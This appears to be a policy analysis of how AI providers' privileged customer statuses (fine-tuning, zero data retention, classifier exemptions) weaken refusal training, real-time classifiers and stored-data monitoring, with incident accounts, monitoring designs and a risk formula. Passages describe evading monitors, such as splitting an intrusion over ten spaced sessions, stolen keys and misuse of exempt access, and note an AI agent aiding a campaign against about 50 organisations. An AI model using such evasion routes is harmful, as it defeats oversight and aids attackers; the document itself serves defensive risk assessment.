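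Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences generated by a misaligned model. They first removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the training could still make the new model misaligned.

The test of the finished model therefore matters more, but Azure's four categories do not cover malware or fraud, two of the subjects on which Qi and colleagues found refusals most vulnerable. A tuned model that had become more willing to write exploits could still pass the test.

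Customers cannot change the thresholds for these checks, and their content filter settings do not affect them. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a training job that failed because the scan found violence in the data, even though Ayala's organisation had approval to modify its content filters. The organisation was building a classifier and considered those examples essential. Ayala asked whether the existing approval could also relax the training checks, but the rules Microsoft had published did not allow this.

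The exemption from the filters did not extend to the checks on tuning, so a mistaken approval would not have relaxed both. This disadvantaged customers with a plausible need to train on violent text, since a classifier can hardly learn to recognise such text without examples of it. Letting customers apply separately for an exemption from the training scan could meet that need while keeping the test of the finished model, but Microsoft's description included no such option.

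It is unconfirmed whether the thresholds are still fixed in 2026. The description covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and Microsoft may have changed the arrangement for later models. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning, and its *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) promoted fine-tuning to customers of its Foundry service in February.

### Who can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its schedule for retiring products. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

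OpenAI will keep running each fine-tuned model, with any weakened refusals, until it retires the base model, so these models will outlast the fine-tuning service. Access to new training now depends on a customer's past use of the service, so "active fine-tuning customer" belongs in the table as a status, although OpenAI did not create it as a mark of trust.

The models that these customers can tune are well behind the frontier. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, and OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of the smallest model in that family, GPT-4.1 nano, for removal on 23 October 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 models as replacements for most of the older language models it is retiring, but the list includes no GPT-5.6 models. Weaker refusals can therefore do less harm, since an intruder would get less help from GPT-4.1 than from a current model.

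However, the closure applies to self-serve tuning and doesn't rule out private arrangements for large customers. OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms also don't show whether Google, Amazon or Anthropic tune their newest models for selected customers. Any such arrangement would need its own row in the table because it could combine weaker refusals with much greater capability.

OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any of them. One category is advice on illicit acts, which is broader than anything on Azure's list. Customers have complained about inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a forum thread, a developer reports that the same data set and settings that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one. OpenAI responded with an update to prevent such failures.

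Once a tuned model is in use, real-time classifiers and monitoring can make up for some of the lost refusals, provided they cover that model. It is unclear whether OpenAI's classifiers cover its tunable GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that assess requests to GPT-5 and later models. The GPT-4.1 models may still have similar protection, so the entry for real-time classifiers should be "not stated".

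Customers also must not be able to fine-tune the safety classifier, because training on harmless data can damage it too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), fine-tuning a safety classifier on the Alpaca dataset raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%.

On Azure, Ayala's organisation could apply its modified filters when it deployed a model, which suggests that the filters also cover fine-tuned models. A customer with approval to turn them off could then run a model with refusals weakened by fine-tuning and no filter to block its answers. The approval would account only for the missing filter. If the tuned model had passed Azure's pre-deployment test, the main remaining safeguard would be abuse monitoring, which the same customer may be eligible to have changed.

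## What a zero-retention agreement removes

A zero-retention agreement can weaken that monitoring too. Providers use the name "zero data retention" (ZDR) for several quite different arrangements, so how much monitoring remains depends on the agreement.

### Four terms in one agreement

A no-logging clause can change whether the provider stores prompts and answers, where it stores them, who may read them, and whether software still checks each request in real time. A hospital that asks for zero data retention (ZDR) normally cares about the first three. It has no reason to want the live checks turned off, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI turns them off as part of ZDR.

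Under its ordinary zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements, Anthropic does not store a customer's prompts and answers except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It does keep its safety classifiers' results, so it can know that a request looked like an attempt to write malware without being able to read the request.

Real-time classifiers also continue to check all traffic, on every platform, under the temporary ZDR for Claude Fable 5 in the exemption table. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models with stricter data rules, the exemption covers only the retention and review of stored data. The "not stated" entry for classifiers in that row can therefore become "unchanged".

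By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention (ZDR), both of which exclude their prompts and answers from those logs. ZDR also turns off some storage that exists for the customer's convenience. Because both options remove the same text from abuse monitoring, they need the same entry in the table.

OpenAI still keeps some data under a zero-retention agreement. It keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. The agreement also doesn't cover some features, such as fine-tuning, so a customer's training examples may stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them.

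The choice of storage region can also affect what OpenAI stores. An organisation that wants OpenAI to keep its data in Japan, Canada or Australia must first get approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. In Europe, OpenAI also accepts two arrangements that keep some of the monitoring. A Japanese insurer with no objection to logging could therefore lose the stored record of its prompts because it wanted its data to stay in Japan. For this reason, regional storage needs its own row in the table, although few people would think of it as a sign that a customer is trusted.

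### A task split over ten sessions

Suppose an intruder wants to break into a company's network and splits the work into ten sessions over two weeks. In one session, the intruder asks how remote-access products handle logins. In others, they ask for a program that reads a product's network messages, for help with a crash caused by an overlong field, and later for a way to start a program when a computer boots. Programmers ask for all of these things every day, so there is no good reason for a classifier that sees one request at a time to block any of them.

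A record lets a provider combine weak evidence from several requests. Suppose, as a rough example, that one customer in 10,000 is an intruder, and that each of the ten requests is twice as likely to come from an intruder as from an honest programmer. After one request, the chance that the customer is an intruder is about 1 in 5,000, so a provider that blocked people on that evidence would block thousands of honest customers for every intruder. If the ten requests are independent pieces of evidence, together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. That raises the chance to about 1 in 11, which is well worth a reviewer's time.

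These numbers are invented, and real requests are not independent, because a legitimate project also produces a series of related questions. But a record can contain much stronger evidence, such as the same product appearing in every session, or a crash from the fourth session reappearing in a finished program in the ninth.

A 30-day record can also miss an intruder who spreads sessions out. If the intruder waits a week between sessions, the record never holds more than five of the ten, and by the same calculation the chance is only about 1 in 300.

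A provider can detect some drawn-out attacks without storing any text. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, sends hundreds of prompt variants that would probably trigger a classifier repeatedly, and a provider that keeps only the classifier's results could still see the burst. Zero data retention harms detection most when no single request looks suspicious.

There is evidence that attackers work across sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that become visible only across many requests. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, took part in an operation against roughly 50 organisations. The agent delegated attack tasks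 to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case suggests that reviewing traffic over a longer period could be useful, but it doesn't establish that a 30-day record would have caught the operation sooner.

### The 30-day rule and its revision

Anthropic's retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applied to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, on every platform that offered them. Customers could keep zero data retention (ZDR) for older models but had to separate that use from their use of Mythos-class models. On Microsoft's platform, they had to open another Azure subscription to do this.

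By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the records. If software flagged a record, one of a small set of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

These controls did not satisfy regulated customers. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms held back from using the new models, according to CX Today, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them.

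On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers, and promised to start rolling it out and publish a technical white paper in September.

Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and the temporary ZDR option. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy.

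In late November, after the revision, Anthropic still required 30 days' retention by default for all six models on its list. The temporary ZDR covers only the three Fable models. Some headlines suggested a broader change, including CX Today's, which had Anthropic dropping the requirement for Mythos as well as Fable 5.1. Only eligible customers can get the ZDR, and they may use it for their own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may also extend it to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic, so a hospital could get ZDR through a software supplier without its own agreement with Anthropic.

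By December, both systems were available, but only to some customers. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's article *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The white paper exists too, since OpenAI now refers customers to its Appendix A for details of one version of PSP. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026) reported on 23 November that Anthropic had opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta. EFS worked on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with support for Microsoft's still to come. If EFS does the same job as the records it replaces, the exemption table's "replaced (planned)" becomes "replaced" for customers in the beta.

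### How Private Safety Processing works

PSP adds a step after the ordinary live checks. According to Convective, which draws on OpenAI's implementation guide, the system records an exchange if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage, on Amazon S3 or Azure, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.

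OpenAI keeps an index of the records and a note of where each one is, but no copies. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open a record. The automated review presumably needs the customer's key as well, in which case the customer could stop the review by withdrawing the key.

Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer investigates using its own records. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account, and the customer may show OpenAI the relevant text to appeal or explain.

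PSP stores only some of the traffic, so it may miss the ten-session attack. If no classifier refers any of the ten requests, PSP can record them only through sampling. At a sampling rate of 5%, the chance that the record contains at least two of the ten is about 9%. At 20%, it is about 62%. Convective does not give OpenAI's rate. Real sessions usually contain many exchanges, which makes detection more likely, and OpenAI could also set the classifier to refer exchanges that are only faintly suspicious. A customer or auditor should still ask for the rate, because PSP's ability to detect a patient attacker depends heavily on it.

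OpenAI has a second version, Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off". Under this version, the records stay on OpenAI's servers in encrypted form, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI can require a customer who already has ZDR to use this version for particular models if it gives written notice in advance.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

In the full version of EFS, which uses all three options, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy of the prompts and answers once they reach the customer's storage. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic. According to Anthropic, these systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, among other things. They can also detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

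When the software finds a likely threat, it creates a file called a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, the file contains no prompts or answers, and the customer can feed it into the software its security team already uses. The customer's staff then handle the case and can look up the conversations in the customer's own storage, which no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can do.

On Amazon Bedrock and on the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the detection software and keeps all the data in its own environment, so Anthropic may be two steps away from any misuse of its own model.

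The table compares what each arrangement leaves the provider.

| Arrangement | Location of prompts and answers | People who can read them | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved reviewers, after a flag | Full text, through software; flagged text, through reviewers |
| Anthropic's ordinary ZDR | None kept, with exceptions for law and misuse | Nobody, with the same exceptions | Classifier results |
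| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage; referred or sampled exchanges only | Customer's staff | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it | Category and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic's EFS, full version | Customer's storage | Customer's staff | Not stated |

The last cell is important because whoever has the power to suspend an account must first learn of the problem. OpenAI gets a signal and can suspend the account based on it. Anthropic's announcement says the flags go "directly to the customer" and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. The company may well receive one, and it can still see some misuse through its live classifiers, but someone filling in the exemption table should ask whether it gets the flags too.

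Neither company says in its announcement whether the software can compare records from different customers. Anthropic justified its 30-day rule partly by the need to connect activity across accounts, and OpenAI listed coordination between accounts among the risks. An intruder who used two customers' accounts for five sessions each might leave too little in either customer's storage to attract attention.

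### Confidentiality and detection

Many customers objected to being monitored because they work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Their own staff are cleared to read this material, but a reviewer at an AI company is not. Anthropic also heard that customers must notify their own clients and change contracts whenever a new supplier handles their data.

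A central store holds a month of sensitive prompts from many companies in one place, so a single break-in could expose them all. Anthropic published a white paper on the threats to its retained data, and the July version of its policy referred to that paper. Customer-held storage spreads the risk over many stores, although some customers will protect theirs less well than Anthropic would.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not forbid all retention of personal data for security, though CX Today presents storage by the provider as a violation. The regulation limits how long and for what purpose a company keeps such data. A bank may still have promised its clients stricter terms than the law requires, and it would have to honor them.

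Attacks like the one split over ten sessions are the reason to keep a record, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputes this. Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, that the two companies differed in August over who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position with EFS.

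Neither company reported in its announcement how many attacks it would have missed without stored records, so it is hard to tell how much the 30-day rule improved safety. Anthropic was willing to give eligible customers plain ZDR for several months with no replacement yet in place, which suggests that it considered the added risk from those customers tolerable.

Gogia thinks verification is harder than building such a system. A bank has to trust that only software reads its records, and the provider has to trust that the records are complete. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes technical guarantees. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that even its operator cannot read, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals,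 incidents and software updates as remaining difficulties. Appeals are difficult because somebody must eventually read the disputed text.

### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both designs leave the investigation to the customer, which works well if the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's access key, the bank wants to catch the thief, and its security team knows far better than Anthropic does which employees normally write code at night.

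Customer-held records are also effective against most dishonest employees. If one of the bank's analysts uses the model to plan a fraud, the analyst probably cannot tamper with the stored records, and the alert goes to colleagues whose job is to look for fraud. As Anthropic pointed out, large companies were monitoring their staff for this long before they used AI.

The protection is weaker if the dishonest employee runs the storage or receives the alerts. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that EFS customers would keep the data under their own retention policies. OpenAI requires its customers to keep the records for 30 days, but an administrator may be able to delete them sooner by changing the settings. OpenAI could discover the deletion if it checked, because its index would still point to the missing records. A provider could also require storage that prevents even administrators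 from deleting records early, and require that alerts go to at least two people in different departments.

The hardest case is a customer that is the attacker, such as a front company that obtained eligibility by deception. It owns the records and investigates itself. It can also see from the alerts which of its attempts the software noticed, and adjust the next one. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, the same attacker would not have controlled the evidence, and an approved reviewer could have read it.

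OpenAI's signal helps here because a front company cannot stop OpenAI from suspending it. But a category and a severity are little evidence for judging a customer. A security firm that analyses malware all day may set off serious cyber alerts all day, and OpenAI could find it hard to distinguish from a gang that writes malware. OpenAI can ask for the text, which the honest firm has every reason to provide, but the gang can refuse, claim that its clients forbid disclosure, or send a harmless selection. The signal is therefore least informative for customers with a good reason to do alarming work, who are also the most likely to ask for weaker classifiers.

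OpenAI also has a power called Safety Retention for such cases. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, it can withdraw ZDR for particular models, keep the exchanges its classifiers flag and have people read them. It must first notify the customer in writing. This notice is fair to an honest company with duties to its own clients, but it gives a guilty one time to stop or move elsewhere, and the new records would cover only what the company does afterwards. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw its temporary ZDR in response to misuse.

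Customer-held logs therefore keep monitoring largely intact against misuse by outsiders and most employees, but not if the customer itself is dishonest. The exemption table should list monitoring as "replaced" only if the provider receives an alert it can act on and the customer cannot quietly delete the evidence. Otherwise the entry should be "weakened", and under a one-layer limit the status would have used up its one exemption. Most customers eligible for these systems are large, regulated companies, which makes a criminal customer unlikely but also means that much depends on the employee who decides whether a company is eligible.

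## How a privileged status reaches the wrong hands

If the provider approves a front company, the wrong people hold the privileged status from the start. An honest company's status can also reach an attacker later, through a stolen key, a dishonest employee, a contractor, a reseller or a change in the company's business. Each route calls for a different check, and some exemptions remove the one the provider would need.

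### Six routes and their checks

The account check is the main defence against a false application. In 2025 Anthropic manually vetted customers who wanted models without real-time classifiers, examining whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how it protected its information. No exemption can remove this check, because it happens before any exemption is granted. But if a well-prepared front company passes, the provider can usually discover the mistake only from how the company uses the model, and zero data retention (ZDR) removes most of that evidence.

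Correct vetting can also be out of date two years later. A penetration-testing firm, which companies hire to test their networks by attacking them, might run short of clients and start selling break-ins. The account check won't detect this unless the provider repeats it, and a repeat check would reveal a new owner more easily than a new intention. Stored-data monitoring is more likely to detect the change because the firm's targets would be different. A real-time classifier would be less useful, even at full strength, because the firm's legitimate prompts also contained attack code.

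To use a customer's exemptions, a thief needs only the customer's API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account. Login and key rules can make the key harder to steal or to use elsewhere. If they fail, the provider has to detect the theft from changes in the account's traffic. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers, though it may still be able to compare times, volumes and network addresses. It therefore has no record of the subject matter, which would show that someone using a bank's account had started asking about hospital networks.

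A dishonest employee has a genuine login and may work at the usual hours, so checking logins and hours of use doesn't help much. The best evidence is the content of the requests, which customer-held monitoring preserves for the employer.

Contractors and vendors bring in people the provider has never assessed. The provider vets a company, the company hires a supplier, and the supplier decides whom to employ. The supplier's own screening should keep an attacker out, and an exemption doesn't remove it because it isn't one of the provider's safeguards. But the provider may not know how good that screening is.

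Resale creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Hundreds of a reseller's users may look like one account to the provider, and even complete records can mix an attacker's prompts with other users' prompts. The reseller has to check its buyers and keep each buyer's traffic separate. If the reseller's ZDR covers those buyers, the provider may have neither their names nor their prompts.

For most of these routes, monitoring stored data is the provider's best way to detect the wrong holder after approval. An exemption from classifiers does less to hide that person than an exemption from monitoring, but it lets them do more harm.

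### Threat variant 4

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considers seven ways someone might get help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one of them, "threat variant 4", an impostor or a thief exploits a trusted user's exemption. Anthropic relied on four controls when it judged this threat unlikely.

Vetting helps stop impostors, while security requirements and searches for leaked keys work mainly against thieves. Anthropic hired outside firms to look for leaked keys, and in particular for markets selling the keys of organisations with exemptions. These firms can find a key that someone posts or sells, but not one that a thief keeps private. Only the fourth control, monitoring how trusted customers use the models, covers both impostors and thieves.

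It is also the only one of the four that needs the customer's prompts, so it is the only one that ZDR weakens. If an impostor also had a classifier exemption, little would expose the deception unless the classifiers kept scoring the traffic without blocking it.

Anthropic's judgement also depends on how long an attack takes. The company expected a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, giving its monitoring many chances to detect the attack. But it acknowledged that someone might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without further help. The assumption is less reliable for cyberattacks, where a single working exploit may be enough. The 2025 judgement therefore only weakly supports giving a security firm the same exemption.

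An exemption may also be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, graders scored answers by the useful details they contained. On seven of the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than answers from a model without safeguards. On one of those questions, the jailbreaks averaged 6.0 and the model without safeguards averaged 9.6. Part of the gap is probably because participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score. Still, an attacker with an exempt account avoids any loss of detail caused by evading the classifiers.

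### Stolen keys

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported in its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that some attempts to misuse AI models involved stolen or misappropriated enterprise customer credentials. It added that these cases are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security explains that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own.

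Anthropic had an interest in stressing this danger because it was explaining why it had introduced an unpopular retention rule, and its announcement gave no number of cases. But the reasoning is sound, and Anthropic (2026) gives an example in that month's threat intelligence report. A hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used stolen API keys and kept up a campaign against several victims. The company presents the case as evidence that AI now lets individuals run operations that once required a well-resourced team, and says it disrupted the activity.

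The case shows that stolen keys can be used in a sustained campaign, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen an exemption. A thief with an ordinary key can run up the owner's bill and hide behind the owner's name, but still faces the usual safeguards. With a key from an exempt security firm, the thief could also avoid some of those safeguards.

### A flag that switched off two safeguards

The largest known gap in Anthropic's safeguards involved contractors rather than the trusted customers in threat variant 4. AI companies pay contractors to converse with their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a failure on the platforms where they do this work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the real-time classifiers for biological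 weapons did not cover those platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that came with a place on a feedback platform. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking. It also stopped the system from recording flagged traffic or sending it for review, so misuse was less likely to be noticed. A one-layer limit should prevent this combination.

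That meant much depended on how well outside vendors screened contractors. Many vendors could not have kept out even the attackers in Anthropic's less demanding threat model, which concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon. Anthropic believes that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. One suitable job would have been red-teaming, which involves deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

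Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

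The result is reassuring about biological weapons, though it depends on how well one model recognised dangerous messages. The search was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. If the contractors had worked under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, Anthropic could not have ruled out eleven months of misuse.

The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic judged threat variant 4 unlikely. In February 2026, Anthropic listed access controls among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, alongside real-time classifiers and offline monitoring. The February report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at the time from "very low" to "low", and says that finding the gap makes it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

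This shows that a provider could list every customer exemption correctly and still miss 50,000 people who have fewer safeguards than most customers. That doesn't directly contradict the 2025 judgement about customers, but it means the exemption table also needs rows for contractors, vendors and internal flags.

### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the plan. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity.

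Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. A spokesperson said the breach had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that one member of the group that gained access was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. SC Media adds that the group also tried unreleased Anthropic models.

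Anthropic's August report gave more details of what is probably the same incident. The Next Web does not link it to the April news stories, but the month and model match, and both involve a vendor's contractor. In this account, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

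The April reports show that an access restriction failed, but not that several safeguards were off. If the August findings concern the same incident, at least one safeguard was off, because Mythos Preview was running without the classifiers that block biological content. The fault that stopped the recording of flagged traffic affected the same platforms until the same month, so that record may also have been missing, though The Next Web's account does not settle this. The outside tip suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring had not caught the access, but the monitoring could have missed it even if it was working.

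David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. His estimate is a guess, but a provider that approves organisations rather than people may examine 40 companies carefully and still know almost nothing about most of the individuals who can use the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* concludes instead that restricting access through vendors' environments is riskier than using technical controls. Technical controls would help against someone who guesses a model's address, but much less against an authorised employee who misuses the model.

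### How often it happens

These cases show that some of the routes are real, but not how often attackers use them to reach an exemption. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total does not separate exempt customers from others, and it may include accounts banned for breaking Anthropic's rules on supported regions rather than for dangerous use.

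It is unconfirmed whether any provider has published a count of misuse by exempted customers. A useful count would give the number of exempt accounts and the number misused, and would separate false approvals from stolen keys. Even a count of zero could miss misuse if many of those accounts had zero data retention (ZDR), since the provider would have had less chance of finding any.

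## Calculating the risk when one status carries several exemptions

Without such counts, nobody outside a provider can say how much harm a privileged status has done. Outsiders can still calculate which arrangements are more dangerous, and how rare dishonest holders must be for a status to add little risk.

### A formula for three layers

Most people who try to misuse a hosted model in a given year use ordinary accounts, but a few have gained a privileged status by deceiving the provider or stealing a key. To succeed, an attacker must get past refusal training, the real-time classifier and stored-data monitoring. The overall success rate is the average of the two groups' success rates, weighted by each group's share of all attackers.

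In symbols, q is the share of attackers who hold the status. Layer i misses an ordinary attacker with probability pᵢ and a privileged one with probability rᵢ. If the status leaves a layer alone, rᵢ equals pᵢ, and if the status removes the layer, rᵢ is 1. The share of attackers who get past all three layers is then

F = (1 − q)p₁p₂p₃ + q r₁r₂r₃

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that an attacker who gets past one layer is no more likely than others in the same group to get past the next. The assumption is too optimistic, but it makes the effect of the status easy to see.

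q is a share of attackers, not of customers. If one customer in 1,000 is exempt, q could be far higher than 0.001, because attackers have a reason to look for exemptions and most customers don't.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Refusal training misses 10% of ordinary attackers, the classifier misses 5% and monitoring misses 20%. The product of these rates is 0.001, so one ordinary attacker in 1,000 succeeds. One attacker in 100 holds the status.

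If the status removes all three layers, every privileged attacker succeeds, and F = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. That is 11 times the rate with no exemptions, and 91% of the successful attackers come from the 1% who hold the status.

The table shows F for every combination of layers that the status could remove.

| Layers the status removes | Privileged attacker's chance of success | F |
|---|---|---|
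| None | 0.1% | 0.00100 |
| Monitoring | 0.5% | 0.00104 |
| Refusal training | 1% | 0.00109 |
| Classifier | 2% | 0.00119 |
| Refusal training and monitoring | 5% | 0.00149 |
| Classifier and monitoring | 10% | 0.00199 |
| Refusal training and classifier | 20% | 0.00299 |
| All three | 100% | 0.01099 |

The effects of exemptions multiply. Removing the classifier makes a privileged attacker 20 times as likely to succeed, removing monitoring makes success five times as likely, and removing both makes it 100 times as likely. A zero-retention agreement that ends monitoring adds only 0.00004 to F if the customer has no other exemption, but 0.0008, or 20 times as much, if the customer is already exempt from the classifier. An employee who assesses the agreement without checking for other exemptions would therefore badly underestimate its effect on the second customer.

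Now suppose the provider grants the three exemptions separately, each to its own random 1% of attackers. The total number of exemptions is unchanged, but hardly any attacker holds all three, and F falls to about 0.00135, an eighth of the figure for the combined status.

The provider can reduce the risk further by adding a compensating control. If the status removes only the classifier, F is 0.00119. If the provider also watches those customers more closely, so that monitoring misses 5% of them rather than 20%, F drops to 0.00104, which cancels most of the risk the exemption added.

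The result depends heavily on q. If the status removes every layer and about one attacker in 1,000 holds it, privileged and ordinary attackers contribute equally to F. Above that share, most successful attacks come from privileged attackers, however good the layers are for everyone else.

### Why average miss rates hide the problem

Each layer's average miss rate is the same in the combined and separate arrangements: 10.9% for refusal training, 5.95% for the classifier and 20.8% for monitoring. A provider that tracks only these averages would not detect the eightfold difference in risk between the two arrangements.

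What differs is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The chance that two layers both miss an attacker is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance between them. For the classifier (layer 2) and monitoring (layer 3), the status contributes a covariance of

q(1 − q)(r₂ − p₂)(r₃ − p₃)

If the status weakens both layers, both brackets are positive and so is the covariance. In the example, removing both layers gives a covariance of 0.0075, so the chance that both miss is 0.0199 rather than the 0.0124 expected under independence. If the status changes only one layer, one bracket is zero and so is the covariance. If it removes the classifier but makes monitoring stricter, the covariance is −0.0014, and the layers miss together less often than they would if they were independent. With all three layers the algebra has more terms, but the gap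 has the same cause.

Engineers worked out this mathematics in the 1980s while trying to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable. Separate teams would write several versions of the same program. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs would together make a very reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was unrealistic even if the teams never spoke to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. The chance that two versions both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard.

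Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The gap can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small made-up example in which each program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

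With customer exemptions, the difficulty of a case depends on the attacker rather than the input. An attacker whose status relaxes every layer is harder for each layer to stop.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions were developed in the same way, so the same inputs were hard for each. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so a covariance replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Because covariance can be negative, two versions can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. Stricter monitoring of customers who are exempt from the classifier relies on the same effect.

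Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance for real software, since developers seldom know in advance which inputs will defeat a method. A provider is in a better position because it knows which accounts are exempt and can direct its reviewers to them, but it has to show that the extra review works. If the stricter monitoring still misses 20% of attackers, the covariance is zero and F returns to 0.00119.

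### The beta-factor method

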